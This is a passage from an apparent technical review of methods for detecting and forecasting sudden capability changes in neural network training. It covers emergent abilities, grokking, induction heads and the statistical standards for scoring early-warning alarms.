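Deriving a measure from the trained network can itself produce what looks like an early signal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. If the measure is the cosine similarity between a checkpoint's weights and the final weights, it must reach 1 at the end of every run. For a large number of weights that started at zero and drifted at random, it would be about 0.5 a quarter of the way through training and 0.71 halfway. In a run where performance jumped late, this curve would look like a mechanism forming in advance. Fitting the measure on some runs and testing it on others avoids the problem, although the same mechanism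 may be in different units in different networks.

Smoothing can also create a false warning. Suppose a measure is 0 until step 1,000 and 1 from then on. A centred moving average over 201 steps starts to rise at step 900, 100 steps before the measure changes, because it already includes the value at step 1,000. A 201-step average over past values only would avoid this, but it would take about 100 steps after the jump to reach 0.5.

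Rajpal and Goodman's half-way marks for Λ and Psi depend on how high each curve eventually rose, so nobody could have recognised them at the time. The minimum of Psi also became identifiable only after later values had risen clearly above the noise.

The choice of runs matters just as much. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs grok, and that a signal appears beforehand in all 20 but also in 40 of the other 80. A study of only the 20 successful runs would find the signal every time, but someone who predicted grokking whenever it appeared would be wrong two times out of three. Such studies need to compare these runs with ones that never grok, like Clauw and colleagues' networks with very strong weight decay.

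### How the yardstick can create the jump

The jump in performance may itself come from the way researchers score the answers. This possibility caused a long dispute about language models.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

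This definition can only be applied in hindsight, because a flat performance curve looks the same whether or not the next larger model will have the ability. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a model of the same general type, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

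Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from the metric. Exact match gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, independently of the others, exact-match accuracy is p to the power L. For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Probability that each token is right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
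|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

A model can improve a great deal at the level of tokens before exact match moves off the floor.

When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored GPT-3's answers to two arithmetic tasks by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved gradually with model size instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. A short test easily misses this, since a model that gets one question in 1,000 right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. That figure would be more informative if we knew how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, because common metrics will appear in many claims whatever the cause.

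Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and had found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed flat. They considered the choice of metric an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because classification tasks showed them too, and partly because it didn't let anyone predict the scale at which a jump would occur. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing. LaMDA's jumps on such tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

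Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. If we don't assume independence, and each token has a 95% chance of being right, exact-match accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on whether the errors are spread over many answers or concentrated in a few. A smooth curve for per-token accuracy therefore doesn't determine when complete answers will become reliable.

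### What later work found

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 language models and plotted their scores against pre-training loss (the average error in predicting text) instead of model size. On four of the 12 test sets, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. On two of these four, both collections of exam questions, the same threshold appeared when they measured the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous metric.

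The Brier score was already improving above the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this need not mean progress on the task. For example, on questions with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to each option gets a better score, 0.75, although neither has any information about the answer. Some of the smooth Brier curves in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis may have the same explanation.

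*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that learned addition from different random starting points. It scores each model by its highest loss on any single token. This measure is continuous, but the scores still fall into separate clusters. A researcher who trains only one model of each size could therefore see a jump at whichever size the model happens to fall in the better cluster.

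Barez and colleagues conclude that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and in internal representations. They add that a sharp change can have a gradual cause. In controlled experiments, many attention heads changed gradually and together produced the jump.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows steady progress. A sudden jump in fully correct answers matters to someone who needs the whole answer to be right, regardless of token-level accuracy, but the finer metric is more useful for predicting that jump.

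### Dividing training into stages

Some methods detect changes during training without testing any particular ability. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around their current values. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the LLC is defined as the exponent λ.

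With a single weight w and a loss of w², the range of acceptable weights has a width of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. A low LLC therefore means that the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss. Hoogland and colleagues call this degeneracy, but it is a property of the weights, whereas Hoel uses the term for different states leading to the same effects.

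Nobody can measure such a volume directly for millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues let a sampler make small random moves around each checkpoint and calculate

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss at the sampled points − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of data samples and β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. Strictly speaking, the LLC exists only at a local minimum of the loss, which a network in training has usually not reached. They report that the estimates are stable anyway.

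Researchers tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) over the training of a language model with two layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages where the LLC curve flattened out, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | the model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | it learned common short phrases and began to use position |
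| 6,500–8,500 | some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from context |
| after 17,000 | nothing significant found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will come next. Unlike a progress measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be used without understanding the mechanism in advance. Training from other starting points gave similar stages. However, Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes after drawing the stage boundaries, and with many possible metrics, some matches are easy to find.

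Hoogland and colleagues also used later data to locate the boundaries. They smoothed the LLC curve with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting curves, and looked for points where the slope was close to zero. A researcher could estimate the LLC during training but would have to wait to learn whether a flat stretch was a boundary or noise. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred.

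Hoogland and colleagues found a possible early sign of emergence. Between training steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together, before this was visible in the outputs or attention patterns. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had already seen them form the circuit.

### Statistics of a small model's text

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition in a model's output. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to produce Shakespeare one character at a time, from five starting points. They labelled a generated word correct if it occurred in the training text, and counted the correct and incorrect words in successive windows of 21 words. They then divided the variance of each count by its mean, a ratio that is 1 for rare, independent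 events.

The ratio for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the ratio for incorrect words did the opposite. The distributions changed shape sharply around epochs 230 to 250, and the average correct word grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, but the loss curve stayed smooth. Hong and Hong interpret this as a reorganisation in which correct words become regular and errors become random.

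Better spelling is enough to explain the swap between the two ratios, without any new regularity. If each of the 21 words is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. When 5% of the words are correct, the ratios are 0.95 and 0.05, and when 90% are correct, they are 0.10 and 0.90.

Hong and Hong's count of correct words may have the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues raised, although Hong and Hong present their measures as continuous and so free of it. A word counts as correct only if all its letters form a known word, which is close to exact match. Gradual gains in predicting letters could therefore produce a sudden rise in correct words, particularly long ones, while the loss stays smooth.

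### Whether grokking is a phase transition

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, like the freezing of water. A steep curve from one network does not establish this. Physicists compare systems of increasing size, because a true transition keeps getting sharper as the system grows, while a smooth crossover eventually stops sharpening.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to transformers learning addition modulo p. They used p as the size of the system and varied the share of all possible sums in the training data. For each network they calculated

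m = ln(variance of the activations in the five main directions / variance in all the others)

If the five main directions hold 90% of the variance, m is ln 9, or about 2.2. A high m means a few directions dominate the representation.

For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different starting weights and combined the results in a ratio called the Binder cumulant:

U = 1 − average(m⁴) / (3 × average(m²)²)

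At a phase transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same point. They crossed where the training data contained about 39% of all sums, or 42% in a follow-up with larger values of p and more closely spaced shares. The variation in m between networks also peaked, and the peak grew with p. A formula in which the peak keeps growing fitted much better than one in which it levels off. The difference was 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, where 10 is usually considered strong evidence.

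This is a better test than fitting a steep curve to one run, because it could have failed at several points. But it compares only two formulas, and the follow-up used just six values of p, so the peak could still level off more slowly. The type of transition is also unclear. U became negative at the two largest sizes, which suggests an abrupt switch between two states, but the networks didn't separate into the two groups that such a switch should produce.

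Bi and colleagues measured m at the end of training. Their result concerns how much data a network needs to grok, and someone watching a run cannot use it to predict when the change will happen.

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) follows networks through training using the gradient, which indicates how training should change each weight. Wang links the weights in an artificial graph. Any weight with an unusually large gradient passes 30% of it to its neighbours, which may then pass on some of theirs, creating an avalanche. The size of the largest avalanche grows with the number of weights to the power D. Wang found that D was 0.90 before the jump in accuracy and 1.20 after it, so with ten times as many weights, the largest avalanche was about 8 times as large before the jump and 16 times as large after it. Random gradients gave a D of 0.99.

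Wang obtained the two values by splitting each run at the epoch where its accuracy jumped, which requires knowing that epoch. Calculating D also requires networks of several sizes (Wang used eight), so it can't be done from a single run. Wang trained and tested the networks on the same four possible XOR inputs, so the main experiment contains no delayed generalisation. Wang refers to a companion study that found the same pattern in modular addition.

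### Correlates, precursors, nowcasts and forecasts

The literature often uses "predict" for four different achievements.

| Term | What the researcher shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate | networks with more of the signal perform better | reservoirs with a positive Psi make more successful forecasts |
| Precursor | the signal changes before the behaviour does | heads start to work together before the model learns from context |
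| Nowcast | data up to now show that a change is under way | the benefit from earlier text starts rising |
| Forecast | a statement made in advance gives what will change and when | at step 5,000, "this model will learn from context by step 10,000" |

A correlate of emergence may give no advance warning, because researchers can measure it on finished networks. A precursor appears before the ability, but researchers usually need a complete training run to establish that order. There is also causal evidence for some precursors. Barez and colleagues describe language models in which attention to syntax formed before a grammatical ability, and suppressing that attention delayed the ability. Even so, a precursor isn't a forecast, because it may also appear in runs where the ability never develops, or the delay may vary too much to be useful.

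Nowcasting a change requires knowing from earlier training runs what its first signs lead to. Induction heads are an example. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which those with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The benefit they drew from earlier text rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Someone training a similar model could therefore measure this benefit at each checkpoint and recognise the change when the benefit passed, say, 0.25 nats.

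In work on emergence, "predicts generalisation" usually means that a measure correlates with generalisation. This is true of the link between Psi and error in Rajpal and Goodman's trained networks, and of Du and colleagues' statement that pre-training loss is a good predictor of performance. Du and colleagues measured the loss and the test scores at the same checkpoints. The rank correlation was −0.996 on a set of general-knowledge questions but only −0.80 on MMLU, one of the exam sets with a threshold. A developer can estimate the loss of a planned model from smaller ones. But before any model had reached a loss of 2.2, that estimate would not have shown that MMLU scores were about to rise above chance.

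## Forecasting sudden changes in training

Researchers have proposed many early signs of sudden changes in training, but they rarely test whether someone could have relied on them during a run. Barez and colleagues describe nearly all the evidence for such warnings as retrospective. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint about small models, is the most thorough attempt to address this. Nobody appears to have replicated its results independently, but its scoring rules are useful even if the results don't hold up.

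### What a scored forecast needs

The event being forecast needs a definition that doesn't depend on the rest of the run. Howe at first dated a capability to when it reached half its maximum in that run. In one public model, an outlier late in training raised that maximum and changed the date. Howe then switched to dating a capability to when it reached an absolute level.

The researcher must also choose the alarm rule before the test runs begin. The rule may use only data logged so far in the run, and it may raise at most one alarm per run. Lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the event. An alarm after the event has no lead time, and a run that reaches the event without an alarm counts as a miss.

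Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the event never happens. A run that stopped too early is a poor test because the event might have happened with more training, so Howe built runs in which the capability could not form. If 10 such runs produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence requires 59 runs without a false alarm.

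A forecast of when a sudden change will happen should include an interval that contains the event as often as the researcher claims. Howe sets the interval's width from the forecast errors on one group of training runs and checks it on another, a method called split-conformal prediction. In a blind test, the researcher fixes every number in the forecasting rule before training new runs, then scores the forecasts once.

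### How induction heads form

In the main experiments, Howe forecasts when a transformer will form induction heads. If a text mentions "Mira Okafor" and later repeats "Mira", a model with an induction head will predict "Okafor" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "Okafor" records that "Mira" came before it. When "Mira" appears again, the later one, an induction head, attends to the position whose record matches the current token. That position holds "Okafor", so the head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

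The induction head searches for information that the previous-token head must write first, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor. An experiment supports this order. According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step directly into the attention calculation. One-layer models then learned from context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so earlier.

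To detect induction, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Howe also measures the copy advantage, the amount in nats by which the repetition improves the model's predictions.

### Forecasting induction in individual runs

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using the same settings but different random starting points. Another 15 runs could not develop induction. Ten of these used the same language without repetition, and five used a model with only one layer.

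The event to be forecast was a copy advantage of at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. The 30 models reached it between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The forecasting rule raised an alarm when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. Howe compared this rule with an alarm based on the training loss.

| Alarm | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|
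| Previous-token head reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 |

Both rules put the runs in almost exactly the right order. Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight to give the loss rule the best chance. But the loss rule is a nowcast, because it reacts when the change is already under way. In at least one run it was 25 steps late. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, which would have hidden this difference.

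The lead of 975 steps is about 15% of the time to the event, and it varied only from 825 to 1,125 steps. Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, and the event fell within that interval in all of the other 15. The 15 blocked runs produced no false alarms.

The forecast is precise, but the step it predicts didn't vary much between runs. Someone who had seen earlier runs could have guessed step 6,525 every time and been off by at most 875 steps. The alarm narrows the range from 1,750 steps to 300, which is useful, but forecasting whether the capability will appear at all would matter more.

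The blocked runs were also an easier test than Howe had intended. Howe expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition, but their scores never exceeded 0.061. In that language, the next token depends only on the current one, so a record of the previous token doesn't help predict it. These runs therefore didn't test what happens when the precursor forms but the capability cannot.

### Three blind tests

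Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new runs. For the third test, Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a multiple of the alarm time.

| What changed | Forecast after an alarm at step t | Events inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 9 of 10 |
| Different learning rate | 1.11t to 1.36t | 5 of 5 |

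None of the tests produced a false alarm. The first two blind tests are good evidence that the rule can still work after some changes to the model and the data. Howe's later experiments showed that it kept working because neither test changed the pace of training much, so the gap between alarm and event stayed close to 975 steps. In the later experiments, halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

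Across 80 runs, the alarm came between 74% and 90% of the way to the event, with a median of 84%. Howe noticed this pattern only after the runs were complete, then used it to set the interval for the third test. Nobody knows why the fraction is so stable, but Howe suggests that different structures compete for the same gradient updates.

The new rule is much less precise than the old one: for an alarm at step 5,500, the interval runs from 6,105 to 7,480, a width of 1,375 steps compared with 300 before. In the original 30 runs, this would be hardly better than giving the same range for every run. The rule is more useful when new settings make the pace of training unfamiliar. Five successes out of five are also weak evidence about coverage, since they are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

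### A language that causes false alarms

Howe next designed a trap language to make the rule fail. In this language, the previous token helps determine the next one, so a previous-token head is useful even when the model cannot develop induction. The simple alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

A combined rule required the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying to pass their thresholds at the same evaluation. It raised no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. It also perfectly ranked 10 runs that did develop induction, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

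This is encouraging, but it's unclear how general the combined rule is. In the original language, early copying behaviour did not predict the event's timing (rank correlation −0.03). In the trap language, the previous-token head forms early for other reasons, so copying behaviour probably determines when the combined alarm goes off. The rule may therefore rely on different signals in different languages. Howe also tried two other trap languages that didn't work as intended before arriving at this one.

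Public language models offer a weaker check. In the Pythia models, the previous-token head was already strong after 1.07 billion tokens. Induction was still absent then but had appeared by the next public checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. The order was the same in two generations of OLMo models. But each suite has only one run per configuration, so we cannot use them to test whether the precursor forecasts differences between runs.

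Howe doesn't claim the method is ready for the largest models. Most capabilities have no known precursor, and a developer who trains one very large model has no blocked runs for comparison. The predictions have dated records in the project's public repository, but no outside body registered them.

### Predicting induction from the training settings

Some forecasts need no signal from the run at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, estimated when induction heads form from the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence):

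updates until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Halving the batch size raises the number of updates by 29% but lowers the number of tokens by 35%. The number of parameters made no significant difference.

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For each of six configurations, three random starting points gave similar results. But this comparison appears to include the runs that Aoyama and colleagues used to fit the formula, and the correlation can be high over such a wide range despite sizeable errors. Pythia's developers used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula predicts induction at about 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found none in Pythia at 1.07 billion.

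The formula can be used before training starts, but it gives the same forecast for all 30 of Howe's original runs. Howe's alarm distinguishes between those runs, but it goes off only after most of the wait for the sudden change is over.

Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all. They trained 60 models on data in which they controlled how often tokens recurred and how reliably the same token followed each time. Induction heads failed to form when either was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads also failed to form in ordinary text when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. Data near the boundary between forming and not forming would be a good source of blocked runs, because these runs would differ only slightly from ones that succeed.

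### Signals that come before grokking

Forecasts of grokking differ in what they forecast as well as in how well they do it.

| Signal | What it forecasts | How researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillations in the early loss | whether the network will grok | yes-or-no classification |
| Sudden irregularity in the model's outputs | that grokking is near | alarms on new runs, with false alarms |
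| Sensitivity to the order of updates | that grokking is coming | lead time in runs that grokked |
| Spectral entropy | how many steps remain | error on runs left out of the fit |
| Weight norm held at a chosen value | how much later grokking will come | fit to experiments |

Howe attributes the 2023 oscillation method to Notsawo and colleagues, who predicted whether grokking would occur but not when. The method showed that the early loss curve is informative, but a yes-or-no prediction has no lead time in Howe's sense.

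Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, give the clearest account of false alarms in grokking. They record the probability that a transformer assigns to the correct answer on 100 training examples, and track how the spread of these probabilities changes. In each short stretch of training, they fit a simple linear rule to the changes. They raise an alarm when the rule's error is more than ten times its baseline for two stretches in a row.

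On new runs, the alarm came before grokking in 4 of the 5 runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps. But it also sounded in 6 of the 12 runs that never grokked, so only 4 of its 10 alarms were followed by grokking. A more sensitive rule caught all five cases but raised false alarms in 11 of the 12 other runs. On another set of starting points, the original rule raised almost no alarms and didn't catch any cases of grokking.

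The same signal gave a grokking run a higher score than a non-grokking run in about 93% of pairs. A signal can separate finished runs well even if no fixed threshold works during training, so it is useful to report both this figure and the alarm's record, which looks much weaker.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, compares the weights after two training updates with the weights after the same updates in reverse order. If the loss surface is flat enough, the order doesn't matter. Xu found that the difference rose sharply before grokking in all 11 runs with a measurable warning on SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions, and in all 15 grokking runs on a task with nested parentheses. Changes to training that increased the difference made grokking happen sooner on both tasks, although too large an increase made training on SCAN unstable.

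For SCAN, Xu fits the formula lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18, which accounts for 99% of the variance. The formula doesn't work as a forecasting rule because its input is the grokking step itself, and solving for it from the alarm step can give more than one answer. An alarm at about step 2,180 fits grokking at either step 10,000 or step 22,000. Beyond about 39,000 steps, the formula gives a lead longer than the whole run. The close fit is partly automatic, because in slow runs most of the time to grokking comes after the alarm. The lead times come only from runs that grokked, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate.

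### Forecasting the number of steps left

Spectral entropy is the basis of a more ambitious forecast. It measures how evenly a representation's variance is spread over its d possible directions. If a share pₖ of the variance lies along direction k, then

spectral entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d

The entropy is 1 when the variance is spread evenly across all directions and 0 when it all lies along one. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that the entropy falls before grokking. They estimate the number of training steps left before grokking as 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65. With an entropy of 0.70, the formula gives about 4,700 steps.

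They report that entropy fell below 0.609 before grokking in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps in advance. Their other figures don't support this. The threshold is the average entropy at grokking, and the ten values range from 0.584 to 0.654, so a run that groks at 0.654 while its entropy is still falling hasn't yet reached the threshold. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different criterion, a drop of 0.05 within five evaluations. On a task with permutations, that criterion detected a drop before grokking in only 5 of 10 runs.

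The headline average error of 3.2% also sounds better than it is. Truong and colleagues fitted the formula to nine runs and applied it to the tenth, but they measured the error one step before grokking, when predicting that grokking would happen immediately would have been more accurate. Their 95% interval is about 6,000 steps in either direction, for an event that came at step 14,360 on average. They compared entropy with six other predictors, but not with the number of steps already taken, which might have done well because any steadily falling quantity can indicate how long training has run.

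They also give a counterexample in a multilayer perceptron, a network without attention. Entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but the network hadn't generalised after 80,000 steps, so the threshold would have given a false alarm.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), a partly overlapping team, study what happens when they control training instead of watching it. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In ordinary runs with the same task and weight decay, grokking came when the norm had fallen to nearly the same value each time. They then held the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value throughout training and found

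grokking time ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

Holding the norm 15% above its usual value, rather than at it, therefore makes grokking take about three times as long. The law closely fitted the results for four sizes of the task. For a transformer without layer normalisation (which rescales activations), the exponent was about twice as large. Adding layer normalisation weakened the link between the norm and the network's behaviour.

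This is stronger causal evidence than a signal from an undisturbed run, but it isn't an alarm, because it forecasts the effect of a change that the researcher makes and requires earlier runs to establish the usual norm. It also shows why a fixed training budget can be misleading. A network with a high norm may seem never to grok only because training stopped too early, so an alarm that seems false in such a run may be correct.

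### When good signals fail

Howe also tested grokking forecasts on 466 runs that learned modular arithmetic or recognised handwritten digits. On the digits, a rule that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on new starting points, about 60% of the grokking delay. The rule lost this lead on runs whose training had been altered to keep the norm at levels where ordinary runs don't generalise. The alterations disrupted the signals that had prevented false alarms in ordinary runs.

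In the arithmetic runs, no rule kept false alarms below 5%. Some networks developed most of the right internal structure but couldn't generalise. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking.

Howe's most impressive early result came from a spectral probe that needed no labels and seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. Howe abandoned the probe after a confirmation test because it raised false alarms on new blocked runs and, within individual runs, had mostly detected Howe's changes to the training rather than the approach of grokking. The initial result had already passed a validation step, so an ordinary split between training and test runs would not have exposed the problem.

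This failure is relevant to other signals that don't depend on a known mechanism. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) proposes a ratio calculated only from a network's hidden states as an early warning of several kinds of change. In one experiment, Yang trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a language model's activations as a large set of features, and measured each feature's purity, meaning how consistently it responds to one part of speech. The tenth of features that were purest after 5% of training had an average purity of 0.82 at the end, compared with 0.47 for the least pure tenth and 0.22 expected by chance. Early purity is therefore useful for forecasting which features will become interpretable, but it doesn't give the training step at which a sudden change will come.

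### Forecasting across model size

A developer may instead want to know whether a planned model will have an ability that smaller models lack. These forecasts compare separate models, so lead time means the difference in scale between the existing models and the planned one.

The main difficulty is that small models may all score at chance. According to Barez and colleagues, Snell and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by fine-tuning small models on the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data lowers the threshold further. One can estimate where the threshold would be without fine-tuning by fitting how it moves with the amount of data. The method predicted whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

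A fourfold range in compute is modest. A developer who increases parameters and training data equally would reach its limit by doubling each. Barez and colleagues give the range but no average error, so it's unclear how often predictions within it would mislead a developer. The prediction is also about whether a model of a given size has the ability, not the training step at which the ability appears.

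Forecasts can also target individual pieces of text. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tried to predict which training sequences a large model would memorise, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the large one. They argued that missing a memorised sequence is worse than raising a false alarm, because a miss could lead the developer to train a full model that leaks private text. The right balance between misses and false alarms therefore depends on how harmful each would be.

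Theory can sometimes supply a rule for how the transition point changes as tasks get larger. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) compares learning a formal language to percolation, in which adding links to a network suddenly joins many small clusters into one large one. In the language model, the links connect entities to their properties. The theory predicts that the transition point is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of entities and the number of properties, so doubling both numbers would double it. The paper does not explain some of the other scaling patterns it reports.

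Model size may have little effect on when induction heads form. If Aoyama and colleagues are right, a small model trained with the same batch and context sizes would show roughly when a model a hundred times larger will form them. They tested this only on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and most abilities have no formula that predicts when they will appear.

Even a good rule for extrapolating across model sizes has to allow for differences between runs. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by van der Wal and colleagues in which runs with different starting points generally developed capabilities at similar stages of training, but a few runs differed substantially. A forecast from one small run to one large run should therefore include an interval that accounts for this variation.

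### A test for measures of causal emergence

No published study appears to have tested how well effective information (EI), Psi or any other measure of causal emergence forecasts sudden changes in training. Clauw and colleagues come closest, claiming that an early peak in synergy predicts grokking. But they produced their non-grokking networks by changing the weight decay or the initial weights, so anyone who knew these settings could have predicted, without measuring synergy, which networks would fail to grok. They set no alarm threshold and reported no lead time, and they say the idea needs to be checked with more models and statistical tests.

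*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that Psi changed direction before a measure of compression did. Both measures are internal, so this order does not establish that Psi gives warning of a change in behaviour. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, EI is higher after a transition in training than before it. This kind of result does not predict the step at which the transition will happen.

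Howe's induction runs would be good for testing either measure because the change is abrupt, a competing precursor is available, and researchers can build blocked runs. Rajpal and Goodman's networks would be less suitable because they show no sudden change to forecast.

Before starting the test runs, the researcher would have to choose and keep fixed the parts, the time step, the text, the estimator and the procedure for calculating the macro variable from the current checkpoint. If this procedure can pick a different variable at each checkpoint, Psi may jump just because the variable changed. Recalculating Psi with the previous checkpoint's variable would show whether this had happened. For EI, the researcher would also have to fix the bins and the range of interventions. The signal should be the gain in EI from coarse-graining, not EI at the detailed level alone.

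Tolle and colleagues note that redundant parts can hide emergence, so an alarm triggered by a positive Psi would miss many events. The alarm would have to depend on how Psi changes during the training run.

In Rajpal and Goodman's experiments, Psi fell early even when there was no real next step to learn. If Psi behaves the same way in transformers, an alarm triggered by a fall in Psi would go off in every blocked run, giving a false-alarm rate of 100%.

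Waiting for Psi to rise again is more promising, because Psi didn't recover in the controls. But noise can look like a recovery. Suppose Psi levels off after its fall and then varies at random, independently at each evaluation. After 100 evaluations, its average value will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the lowest value so far, so an alarm that requires a rise of only 2 standard deviations from that low would sound in almost every run. A higher threshold would prevent this but give somewhat less warning, so the researcher should choose the threshold on one set of blocked runs and test it on another.

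The dip could also make Psi look like a better predictor than it is. If the dip reflects the network moving away from its random starting weights, both it and induction will probably come sooner at a higher learning rate. Their timing would then correlate across runs with different learning rates, even if the two were otherwise unrelated. The main test should therefore use runs that differ only in their starting points.

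The blocked runs should include some that could make Psi raise a false alarm, such as runs on a language in which attention heads learn to work together on something other than induction. To support a false-alarm rate below 5%, the researcher needs at least 59 blocked runs with no alarms. The researcher should also compare Psi or EI with the training loss, the weight norm, the previous-token score and a constant forecast. The weight norm is especially important for EI, which depends directly on the size of the weights.

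To pass, the measure would have to rank new runs better than a constant forecast can, give earlier warning than the loss at the same false-alarm rate, and produce intervals that stay accurate in a blind test with new settings. It wouldn't necessarily have to beat the previous-token head, because many capabilities have no known precursor. For those, a few hundred steps of reliable warning would be useful if the measure didn't require knowing the mechanism in advance.
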